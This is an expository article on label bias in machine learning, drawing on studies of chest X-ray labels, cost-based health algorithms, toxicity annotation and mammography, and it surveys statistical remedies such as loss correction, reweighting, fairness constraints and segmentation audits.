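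In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist read 1,200 reports that the CheXpert labeller had marked "no finding", meaning that the X-ray shows no disease. The label was correct for only 64.1% of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women or between ethnic groups, but it did differ by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those between 18 and 40.

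Some of that age gap may arise because fewer old people have a clear X-ray. Even if the program misread ill patients' reports equally often at every age, a larger share of its "no finding" labels would be wrong among the old. Older patients also tend to have several conditions at once, which makes their reports harder for both the program and the radiologist to interpret. The effect on a classifier trained on the labels is much the same whatever the reason.

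Jones and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a labeller that reads English reports better than Spanish ones. Language models that take context into account agree with radiologists better than the hand-written rules do, but they can only improve the reading of the report. If the radiologist overlooked the disease, even a perfect reading produces a wrong label.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

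A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. Many US health systems use a commercial algorithm to help choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. Need is hard to observe directly, so the algorithm instead predicts what each patient's care will cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined this algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019).

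The algorithm did well when judged by cost. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But at the same score, they were not equally ill. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualify for the programme automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients because Black patients are less likely to receive treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

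The costs were recorded correctly, but using cost to represent need is an error when the relationship between them depends on race. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses a criterion for such stand-in labels that matches the definition of an annotation difference, with need as the true condition Z and cost as the label Y. The bias has the same form as a missed diagnosis, but it can arise without any doctor misjudging a patient.

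### Dialect, and the people who judge it

Classifiers that moderate online comments learn from people's judgements about which comments are offensive. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that, in several widely used datasets, text with features of African American English tended to be rated more toxic. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect.

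That alone doesn't prove that the labels are biased, since tweets in two dialects may also differ in what they say. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The tweet's words were the same, so at least some of the original labels came from misreading the dialect. The experiment shows that the annotators' standard depended on what they knew about the speaker, but it can't establish which label is right, because annotators who know the dialect might be too lenient.

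*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated moderation, reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets and found the same racial bias in all five. It also describes a different fault that produces similar complaints. If words for an identity occur mostly in abusive training examples, a model can learn a spurious correlation and treat the words themselves as abusive, even if every label is correct.

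Annotators' own beliefs affect their judgements too. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 people in the United States rate the same 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. Annotators who endorsed more racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators). Race mattered less than belief for these posts, which Black annotators rated 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59. More conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more toxic.

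Fifteen hand-picked posts are a small sample, so the researchers ran a second study in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. This is closer to how developers build real datasets. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts. With so few annotators per post, the average label depends heavily on who they are. If the whole pool leans one way, averaging more ratings makes the labels more consistent but doesn't remove the bias. The researchers also found that scores from PerspectiveAPI, a popular toxicity detector, were closer to the ratings of annotators with more racist beliefs on anti-Black posts.

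Toxicity can't be measured the way a patient's airflow can. The notation has a true condition Z behind each label, but people who agree on every fact about a post can still disagree about whether it is offensive. Someone therefore has to decide whose judgement counts before anyone can say how far the labels are wrong.

### When a different standard is right

Doctors should take age into account when diagnosing osteoporosis, the earlier example of a fair annotation difference. Suppose that a CT scan fits osteoporosis and a similar disease equally well, and that osteoporosis is four times as common as the other disease among patients of 75 but only a quarter as common among patients of 35. The probability of osteoporosis is then 80% for the older patient and 20% for the younger one. A doctor who gave both the same diagnosis would be wrong more often than one who diagnosed osteoporosis in the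 older patient and the other disease in the younger.

Jones and colleagues expect a model trained on such diagnoses to pick up signs of age in the scan, such as bone density, and they consider this desirable as long as the hospitals that use the model diagnose in the same way. The doctors' use of age makes the labels more accurate on average, whereas missing COPD in Black patients makes them less accurate.

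### How a model inherits the bias

Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that even a model with no error on its training data would reproduce the bias in that data.

Suppose annotators record a share m of one group's positive cases as negative, choosing them at random. For a case with features x in that group, the probability of a positive label in the training data is

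P_train(Y=1 | x, a) = (1 − m) · P(Y=1 | x, a)

where the probability on the right is the one that correct labels would give. If m is 25%, a case with a true probability of 0.6 has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 in the training data. A model that predicts "positive" above 0.5 now gets it wrong.

This applies to a model that can tell which group the case belongs to. If the model can't tell, and the two groups are the same size and the same features are equally common in both, the figure is the average, (0.45 + 0.6)/2 = 0.525. The correct labels in one group therefore keep the prediction positive for both groups.

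| True probability | Model can see the group: mislabelled group | Model can see the group: other group | Model cannot see the group: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The model's predictions change only for borderline cases. If group membership is an input to the model, predictions flip for cases with a true probability between 0.5 and 0.67, while a clear case at 0.9 keeps its prediction. If it isn't, the range narrows to 0.5–0.57, but predictions flip in both groups, including the one whose labels were correct.

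The size of the mislabelled group also matters. If it supplies a share w of the cases that look alike, a model without group membership as an input gives those cases (1 − mw) times their true probability. With w at 80%, the case at 0.6 falls to 0.48, and its predicted label flips in both groups. The equal-sized example avoids this because it has enough correctly labelled cases to offset the mislabelled ones.

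When a model can't tell groups apart, label bias creates no gap between them, so Jones and colleagues conclude that measures of fairness between groups may be unsuitable for such data. A hospital could compare men with women, find no gap, and still be using a model that misses more disease than it should.

### How visible are groups in medical images?

To test whether real models can identify the group from an image, Jones and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it. They used five datasets and the group attributes that came with them, for a total of eleven combinations. The table gives the AUC for each combination.

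| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Retina | 0.642 | 0.812 | not tested |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | not tested |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | not tested | not tested | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

A chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly, and a photograph of the retina reveals it only weakly.

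To test how this affects the harm from biased labels, the researchers relabelled a random 25% of the positive cases in one group of each pair as negative. They trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on unaltered labels. In the five combinations where the group was hardest to identify (AUC below 0.9), the altered labels did no statistically significant harm to either group. As the AUC rose above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group's accuracy mostly stayed the same.

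The one exception was MIMIC with patients grouped by sex, where accuracy also fell significantly for the group with correct labels. The researchers believe the model learned separate rules for men and women, so it had fewer examples to learn each rule from. If that is right, biased labels in one group can reduce how much the other group benefits from shared data.

To see what the models had learned, the researchers froze each disease classifier except for its last layer, and retrained that layer to predict the group. Models trained on the altered labels encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it, but models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. This supports the explanation that the biased labels led the models to use information about the group, as the formula predicts.

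These results don't establish 0.9 as a general limit. All six combinations above it are chest X-rays and all five below it are photographs of skin or retinas, so the datasets differ in much more than how visible the group is. PAPILA is also the smallest of the five datasets, and its models appeared to improve with worse labels, which suggests that chance had a large influence on its results. Finding no significant harm in a small dataset is weak evidence that there was none. A better test would keep the images and the task the same and change only how visible the mislabelled group is.

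### Mammograms and the choice of threshold

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) come close to that test in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. They trained models to separate mammograms of dense breast tissue (categories C and D) from those of less dense tissue (A and B). They grouped the images by scanner maker, with 89.0% from Hologic, 8.3% from GE and 2.7% from Fujifilm. A classifier could identify the maker perfectly. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which no model could tell apart.

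In each experiment, the researchers relabelled 30% of one group's category C patients as not dense. They confined the errors to C because annotators are most likely to confuse it with the neighbouring category B. Developers normally choose the threshold for a model's score on a validation set, which is data kept out of training and used for choosing settings. The researchers chose the threshold at which the model flagged 10% of the negative images, once using correct validation labels and once using labels with the same errors as the training data.

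The table gives the true positive rate of the mislabelled group, measured against the correct labels.

| Mislabelled group | Trained on correct labels | Biased training labels, correct validation labels | Biased training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.728 |
| GE | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.726 |
| Hologic | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.518 |
| A random third | 0.916 | 0.910 | 0.826 |

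When the label errors were in the Hologic images, the model detected 89.8% of the dense ones with a threshold set using correct labels and 51.8% with one set using biased labels. The model was the same in both cases and still gave dense images higher scores than the others. The drop in detection came almost entirely from the misplaced threshold.

Rough arithmetic explains the size of the fall. The full dataset has about 96,000 images that are truly not dense. Relabelling 30% of the Hologic patients in category C adds about 23,000 dense images to the recorded negatives, making up about a fifth of them. The model correctly gives these images high scores, but the rule allows it to flag only 10% of the recorded negatives. It can therefore flag at most about half of the mislabelled images, even if it flags no other recorded negatives. Since the mislabelled images look like any others in category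 C, the threshold also rejects about half of the rest of that category. The true positive rate also fell for patients with other scanners, to 0.844 for Fujifilm and 0.828 for GE.

Correct validation labels helped the two small groups much less. The model could recognise a Fujifilm image and had learned to give dense Fujifilm images lower scores. The threshold hardly moved in response, because nearly all the images that determined it came from Hologic scanners. The errors harmed only the Fujifilm patients, and performance on images from the other two makers changed little.

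The errors affected all three random groups equally, as the theory predicts for groups that a model can't tell apart. They did almost no harm when the validation labels were correct, but when those labels were biased, the true positive rate fell to about 0.83 in every group. An audit that compared the groups would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Stanley and colleagues used the same images and task throughout, so differences between datasets cannot explain their results. But the random groups differed from the scanner groups in size as well as visibility. The researchers also used scanner makers in place of patients' demographic groups, which are rarely so easy to tell apart, and tested only one rate of mislabelling. They also assumed that the original density labels were correct.

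### How biased test labels hide the damage

All the results so far come from tests against correct labels. In practice, developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data, so both contain the same kinds of labelling errors.

Suppose a group has 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, and its doctors have recorded the 25 mildest cases as healthy. A model that has learned the doctors' standard flags only the other 75 ill patients. It matches the recorded labels perfectly but misses a quarter of the ill patients. A better model flags exactly the 100 ill patients, but measured against the recorded labels it has a false positive rate of 25/125, or 20%. If a second group's labels are all correct and both models match them exactly, the better model appears to over-diagnose the first group, while the worse model appears fair.

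Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) make the same point about published studies in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. When training and test labels share a bias, an unfair model may show no disparity, while a fair model can be expected to show one because its correct predictions for mislabelled patients count as errors.

Random errors are easier to detect than this. If the doctors had missed 25 patients at random, the 75 with a correct diagnosis would be a fair sample of everyone who is ill, and the share of them that a model flags would be a good estimate of its true sensitivity. This is one reason a fairness measure can sometimes expose label bias even without clean test data, as Jones and colleagues mention. However, *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that random errors increase a model's measured error, which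 does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse. A group with carelessly recorded labels may therefore look badly served when it is not.

Trying to be fair according to a biased label can do further harm. Mhasawade and colleagues show this with synthetic insurance records that Obermeyer and colleagues released to imitate the data from the original study. They first trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the 55th percentile of the score, where a doctor considers a patient for the care programme, white patients had higher costs than Black patients. A developer who trusted the cost label would see this as a flaw and might add race to the model. When Mhasawade and colleagues added it, the costs at that score became equal, but the gap in chronic illness widened.

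This is probably because a model given race as an input can learn that Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, and lower their scores. A Black patient then has to be even sicker to reach the same score. Anyone who looked only at costs would have counted this as an improvement.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers disputed in *Nature Medicine* how much biased test labels matter. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had trained classifiers on each of three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images). They defined a model's under-diagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model marks "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the collection with the most information about patients, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with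 low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

The pattern for sex and age was similar in two of the other three experiments. In the third, which used ChestX-ray14, the most affected groups were men and patients over 80. This result is weaker evidence because the test data included only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the images come from a research hospital that selects patients for the illnesses it studies.

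Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random noise alone did not explain these mistakes. Noise would make a model both miss more disease in a group and falsely diagnose more of its healthy members, but the groups with more missed disease had fewer false diagnoses. They acknowledged that the labels, which came from clinical records, might already contain doctors' biases, and they thought the models were amplifying those biases.

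Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the experiment couldn't establish this, mainly because its test data came from the same random split as its training data. If the labels are biased, the test doesn't measure under-diagnosis properly. If the test labels are accurate enough to measure it, the training labels are too, so the models had no label bias to learn.

They had another explanation for the pattern. In CheXpert, 21% of Black women under 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 15% of white and 14% of Asian women of that age. For women over 40, the figures are between 7% and 9%. Chest X-ray models can recognise such groups, so their predictions can reflect the higher rate of clear X-rays among young patients. With one threshold for everybody, such a model will miss more disease among young patients and give them fewer false diagnoses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern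 as evidence against noise, which it is, but it doesn't distinguish biased labels from a difference in prevalence.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued that groups should have equal rates of under-diagnosis even if the disease is less common in some of them, roughly because the cause of the disparity is irrelevant to a patient whom the model wrongly declares healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues think the cause matters because it determines what developers can do. Developers can correct for prevalence by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, but labels that follow inconsistent standards probably need new annotation.

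According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, a news report on the exchange, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several of the criticisms, including those about prevalence and training on biased data. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that must be addressed before hospitals use such models.

The critics make the stronger argument about causes. The models do disagree with the recorded labels more often, and in a particular direction, for some groups, but the study doesn't show that they learned this from doctors who under-diagnose. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* adds some support for the prevalence explanation. At a fixed threshold, its standard model for MIMIC-CXR also under-diagnosed Black patients more than white patients and gave them fewer false diagnoses, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in AUC or in calibration (how well predicted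 probabilities match observed frequencies). This pattern would be expected if the model ranks patients equally well in both groups but the same threshold produces different error rates. However, these measurements use the same doubtful labels.

The radiologist's check of 1,200 reports found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how accurately the program read them, which counts against the program as the source of a racial gap. But the radiologist saw only the text, so the check could not detect diseases that the original doctors had overlooked. For age, the label errors don't match the models' measured under-diagnosis in any simple way, because the "no finding" labels were least reliable for the oldest patients, while under-diagnosis was highest for the youngest.

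*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports similar disparities in a newer model, which learns from images and text together. On MIMIC, the model's under-diagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Groups with more under-diagnosis again had less over-diagnosis, so the same two explanations remain possible.

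Outcomes that don't depend on a radiologist's opinion could help to separate them. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* makes a first attempt by comparing the model's scores with deaths in hospital and length of stay. If doctors had overlooked serious disease in one ethnic group, more of its members should have died than the scores implied. Death rates at a given score were similar across ethnic groups, except for patients recorded as "Other", whose death rate was higher. Death in hospital is a crude measure, though, and would not reveal a small tumour that a doctor missed. Length of stay differed strongly by age at the same score, but hospitals may simply keep older patients longer, which would make length of stay itself a biased label.

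## What can be done about labels that are biased against a group?

More data from the same labelling process won't correct label bias. If annotators miss a quarter of a group's positive cases, a case with a 0.6 probability of being positive has a 0.45 probability of being labelled positive, and more examples only let a model estimate the 0.45 more precisely. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows that ordinary training can fail even with unlimited data. In the paper's model, if fewer than half of the cases that the best rule would flag have a positive label, the classifier with the lowest error on those labels calls everyone in the group negative.

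Many methods for handling wrong labels assume that errors are random and equally likely in both directions. If the error rate is below half, such errors move every probability towards 0.5 but not past it, so a model with enough data still makes the right decision. One-sided errors can move a probability past 0.5. For example, suppose 60% of similar cases are positive, but annotators record a quarter of the positive cases as negative. The share labelled positive falls to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, so the model learns to predict negative. If the annotators had also recorded a quarter of the negative cases as positive, the share would be 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, and the model would still predict positive.

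A correction that ignores groups can also go wrong. Suppose 25% of one group's positives are mislabelled as negative, another group of the same size has no label errors, and a developer corrects both for the average error rate, 12.5%, by dividing each predicted probability by 0.875. With a threshold of 0.5, a case in the first group with a true probability of 0.55 comes out at 0.47 and is still wrongly classified as negative. A case in the second group with a true probability of 0.45 comes out at 0.51 and is now wrongly classified as positive.

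Other methods give less weight to examples the model fits badly, on the assumption that their labels are more likely to be wrong. This works poorly when the errors follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern and then fit the wrong labels as easily as the right ones.

### New labels, or a verified sample

The most direct remedy is to relabel every group under one protocol. This works only if the new annotators can see what the old ones missed. For X-rays, they have to look at the images again, not just the reports. New annotators who share the old ones' prejudices will repeat their errors.

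When the label is a stand-in, such as the cost of care, developers can choose a better stand-in. In simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, when models were trained on an unbiased stand-in, a given score corresponded to the same true risk in both groups. But developers need at least one unbiased measure to find out that another is biased, and it should be reasonably precise. The noisier of two unbiased measures showed a smaller disparity, so a noisy measure could hide a real one.

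Relabelling everything is expensive, but having an expert check a random sample from each group can show whether there is a problem and roughly how large it is. Suppose a group has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, and doctors have recorded 50 of those as healthy. The 850 patients recorded as healthy then include 50 errors, or 5.9%. An expert who checks 200 of the 850 at random will find about 12 errors. Allowing for chance, that suggests between about 22 and 78 errors among the 850, which would mean doctors missed between about 13% and 34% of the ill patients.

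The sample of cases to verify has to be random, because checking only the cases where a model disagrees with the label would miss every error the model has learned to repeat. Verified cases are also useful for setting the threshold. In the mammogram experiment, correct validation labels prevented most of the damage when the mislabelled group was the largest, but they helped small groups much less.

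### Correcting the loss

If the error rates are known, a developer can keep the biased labels and change the loss instead. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, do this with separate rates for each group. Let ε⁺ be the share of a group's positive cases recorded as negative, and ε⁻ the share of its negative cases recorded as positive. The loss for a prediction f becomes

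recorded positive: [(1 − ε⁻) ℓ(f, +) − ε⁺ ℓ(f, −)] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

recorded negative: [(1 − ε⁺) ℓ(f, −) − ε⁻ ℓ(f, +)] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

On average over the random errors, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels.

Suppose annotators miss a quarter of the positives in a group, and 100 similar cases from that group each have a true probability of 0.6 of being positive. About 45 will be labeled positive and 55 negative. If the loss simply counts errors, it is 45 when the model calls them all negative and 55 when it calls them all positive, so ordinary training chooses negative. When the loss is corrected with ε⁺ = 0.25 and ε⁻ = 0, a negative prediction adds 1/0.75 = 1.33 for each case labeled positive, for a total of 60. A positive prediction adds 1 for each case labeled negative and subtracts 0.33 for each case labeled positive, for a total of 55 − 15 = 40. The model now chooses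 positive. These two totals are the numbers of errors the model would make against the correct labels.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by randomly flipping training labels at different rates for each group and leaving the test labels unchanged. They compared it with a model trained on the flipped labels without correction. All models had a fairness constraint. The table gives the "gap", which is the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rate, in percentage points, and then accuracy.

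| Prediction task | No correction | Corrected, known rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 8.4; 76.1% | 1.5; 81.2% | 1.4; 76.0% |
| Arrest, four groups | 12.9; 53.7% | 0.9; 65.7% | 2.5; 58.8% |
| Violent crime, four groups | 7.2; 52.2% | 4.8; 53.1% | 7.8; 55.4% |
| Credit risk (German) | 2.7; 70.5% | 11.8; 68.5% | 11.1; 71.5% |

The correction worked well on the first two tasks when the rates were known. Estimated rates were less reliable, and on the credit data the gap grew even with the true rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the credit dataset is small, with about 1,000 people. The formula supports this explanation. Men in the credit data had error rates of 0.35 and 0.55, so their losses were divided by only 0.10, which gave each flipped label a large effect. Men in the income data had the same rates, but that dataset has 32,561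 people, enough for the flips to average out.

The method also makes results worse when the labels need no correction. When the researchers applied it with estimated rates to the original income labels, the gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points and accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0%.

Two assumptions are more doubtful than the formula itself. The first is that errors are random within a group. If doctors mostly miss mild cases, a single error rate corrects too little for mild cases and too much for severe ones. The second affects the fairness constraint, which Wang and colleagues also adjust for label errors, but not the correction of the loss. Their adjustment assumes that a prediction depends on the true condition only through the recorded label. But if labels flip at random, a new case's features depend on its true condition, not on its recorded label. For a rule that flags 90% of positives and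 10% of negatives, with equal numbers of each and 30% of labels flipped both ways, their adjustment gives a true positive rate of 56% instead of 90%.

### Reweighting under an assumed form of bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, avoid the need for error rates by assuming more about the annotator. They suppose that the true labels meet some fairness criterion, such as equal shares of positives in every group. The annotator tries to be accurate but has a bias, and so produces the labels closest to the truth that still show a certain amount of unfairness. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It follows that

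P_true(y | x) ∝ P_recorded(y | x) · exp(Σ_k λ_k c_k(x, y))

where each c_k expresses one fairness criterion and λ_k is the strength of the corresponding bias. A developer can therefore recover the true labels' pattern by giving examples different weights. For one disadvantaged group, this means weighting its recorded positives e^λ times as heavily as its recorded negatives. The algorithm trains a model, measures how far it is from the criterion, adjusts λ and trains again.

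The weight in effect multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for every case in the group, but random omissions don't reduce the odds by the same factor for every case. If annotators miss a quarter of positives, a case with a true probability of 0.5 appears at 0.375, and multiplying the odds by 1.67 restores it to 0.5. A case with a true probability of 0.9 appears at 0.675, and the same factor raises it to only 0.78. The model would make the right decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but its probabilities would be wrong.

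To test the method, Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of training images to "2". A model trained on these labels scored 88.2% on correctly labelled test images. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, compared with 94.1% for a standard method of constrained training and 97.9% for a model trained on correct labels. But they gave the algorithm the true proportion of 2s, 10%. The test also had no groups, so it shows that reweighting can undo a known distortion, but not that it finds the right correction for a disadvantaged group.

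They also tried the method on five common fairness benchmarks. On the income data, it cut the disparity in positive predictions from 0.117 to 0.004, while error rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. This error is measured against the recorded labels, so it doesn't show whether the predictions got closer to the true labels or further from them. If a disease really is more common in one group, a method that aims for equal shares will introduce errors into correct labels.

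Labels can also be biased against a group when its share of positive labels equals the other group's, as an example from Blum and Stangl shows. One group has 800 people, of whom 200 are truly positive, the same 25% as in the other group. Two thirds of its negatives never enter the dataset, and annotators record half of its positives as negative. The dataset then contains 400 people from this group, 100 of them labeled positive, which is again 25%. A developer who compares the groups' shares sees no reason to reweight. But a model that calls everyone in this group negative makes 100 errors against the recorded labels, as many as a perfect model.

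### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Imposing a fairness constraint usually lowers accuracy on the training labels, but when those labels are wrong, it can bring the model's predictions closer to the truth. In Blum and Stangl's analysis, equal opportunity works best. This constraint requires the same true positive rate in both groups, measured against the recorded labels.

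Suppose the best possible rule has an error rate of 20% in both groups, and annotators record half of the smaller group's positives as negative. The rule flags 1,000 people, 750 from the larger group and 250 from the smaller. In the larger group, 600 have a positive label and 150 a negative one. In the smaller group, 200 are truly positive, but only 100 of them have a positive label, so 150 of the 250 have a negative one.

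Without a constraint, the model classifies the 250 as negative, which reduces the recorded errors among them from 150 to 100. With the constraint, it can only do this if it also classifies the 750 as negative, which raises the errors among them from 150 to 600. This would remove 50 errors but add 450, so the model keeps the best rule for both groups.

In general, if r is the smaller group's share of the population, η the error rate of the best rule and ν the share of its positives that annotators miss, the best rule wins when

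(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, this is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If the mislabelled group makes up 80% of the population, it is 0.12 − 0.16 = −0.04, and the model calls everyone in both groups negative. If the group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule's error rate is below a third, the constraint works unless the annotators miss every positive. The result also covers data that is missing some of the group's positives or negatives. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also prove that the conditions still guarantee recovery when the best rule's error rate varies from case to case but stays below a fixed limit.

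This is an impressive result because the developer doesn't need to know how biased the labels are. But it depends on several strong assumptions:

- The two groups have the same share of positives, and the best rule is equally accurate in both.
- Annotators miss positives at random, so the recorded positives are a fair sample of the true ones. If they miss the mild cases, the best rule has a higher recorded true positive rate in that group, and the constraint rules it out.
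- Annotators never record a negative as positive.

The last assumption explains why Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the same constraint. They considered two identical groups, one with correct labels and one with errors in both directions. For example, a rule might flag 90% of positives and 10% of negatives in groups with equal numbers of each. If 30% of the second group's labels are flipped, its recorded positives are 70% actual positives and 30% actual negatives, so the rule's recorded true positive rate there is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, against 90% in the first group. A model that applies one rule to both groups can equalize these rates only by flagging positives and negatives at the same rate, which makes it useless.

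In an experiment on income data, Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels, in both directions, and required the classifier to have equal true positive rates for men and women. The false positive rate for men, whose labels were correct, rose from 47% to 84%, and accuracy for men fell from 80% to 73%.

The choice of constraint matters too. Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. If annotators miss any positives, this rules out the best classifier, because the missed cases it correctly flags count as false positives. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. It fails in an example where half of one group's positives are missing from the data, because a perfect classifier would flag a third of that group and half of the other.

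### Auditing labels when no correct ones exist

All of these remedies require some knowledge of the errors, such as their rate or direction. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) try to learn this from the biased data alone. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object, such as a skin lesion, so the label is an outline. Annotators may bias these labels by drawing outlines too tightly or too loosely for one group.

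The researchers use confident learning, which looks for labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. They split the images into five parts, train a model on four and apply it to the fifth, and repeat this until every image has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. For each class (object or background), they set a threshold equal to the model's average predicted probability of that class across the pixels labeled as that class. A pixel's label is suspect if the model assigns the pixel to the other class with a probability above that other class's threshold.

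For each group, the audit reports a suspected error rate, which is the number of suspect pixels divided by the area that either the recorded outline or the model's covers, averaged over images. It also reports the ratio of the two groups' rates, which shows whether the suspected errors are concentrated in one group. Finally, it reports a direction, which is the number of suspect pixels inside the recorded outline minus the number outside it, divided by the same area. If an annotator marks 80 pixels and the model confidently marks those 80 and 20 more, the suspected error rate is 20% and the direction is −20%, which means the annotator's outline is too small.

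In the main test, the researchers used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines for some of the women. The suspected error rate stayed around 3% for men but rose for women, from 3.1% with no shrinking to 9.3% with a quarter of the outlines shrunk and 15.0% with half. The direction was correctly negative.

Ordinary measures were misleading here. When the share of shrunken outlines rose from half to three quarters, the gap between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the recorded outlines, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points against the correct ones.

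However, the audit can miss a bias that affects every label in a group. When all of the women's outlines were too small, the model learned to draw small outlines for women, so its outlines no longer differed from the labels. In one set of estimates, the suspected error rate over all images was 2.1% with no bias, 7.6% with half of the women's outlines shrunk and 3.1% with all of them shrunk, so an auditor could mistake the most biased dataset for one with few label errors.

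The audit also works poorly when the bias is subtle or when one group's images are harder to outline. On pictures of cells, where one annotation style produced outlines about 4% larger than another, the suspected error rate hardly changed as the larger style became more common in one group. On skin lesions, the rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers added any bias. The labels for darker skin could be worse, or the lesions could be harder to outline, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

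### Predicting in one annotation style

For the remedy, Parikh and colleagues train the model to imitate each group's annotation style and then use only one of them. A segmentation model has an encoder, which turns the image into a set of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an outline. Their subgroup-conditioned decoder multiplies each feature by a number and adds another, and both numbers depend on the group:

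f′_k = γ_{g,k} f_k + δ_{g,k}

During training, g is the image's own group. When the model is in use, g is always a reference group whose labels the developer trusts more, so every image gets an outline in that group's style. The developer can also exclude the other group's boundary pixels from the loss. An automatic version uses whichever group the model fits better in the first few rounds of training as the reference.

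The table compares this with other remedies. Each cell gives the overlap between the predicted and reference outlines (the area they share as a percentage of the area that either covers), with the gap between groups in brackets. In the face data, half of the women's outlines were too small. Feature alignment makes the model's internal features similar across groups. The last two of the older methods are designed for random label noise.

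| Method | Faces | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 (5.5) | 91.2 (4.4) | 81.7 (19.6) |
| Equalised-odds penalty | 93.0 (5.7) | 91.9 (3.6) | 79.8 (13.9) |
| Demographic-parity penalty | 93.0 (5.6) | 92.0 (3.4) | 79.6 (13.6) |
| Adversarial feature alignment | 92.4 (6.7) | 91.8 (3.7) | 80.3 (13.9) |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 92.3 (6.6) | 91.0 (3.9) | 80.0 (14.6) |
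| Bootstrapping | 92.8 (5.8) | 91.0 (3.7) | 80.2 (14.7) |
| Subgroup-conditioned decoder | 96.8 (0.5) | 91.8 (3.6) | 85.8 (6.7) |
| The same, automatic reference | 93.7 (4.2) | 92.5 (3.2) | 87.4 (6.2) |

On faces, none of the older methods shown did better than ordinary training, but the new method nearly closed the gap. When all the women's outlines were shrunk, the new method reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points, while the noise-robust methods left it at about 21. On skin lesions, the older methods narrowed the gap but lowered the average overlap. These lesions have no single correct outline, so the figures measure agreement with chosen reference outlines. On cells, where the bias was slight, the fairness penalties did about as well as the new method.

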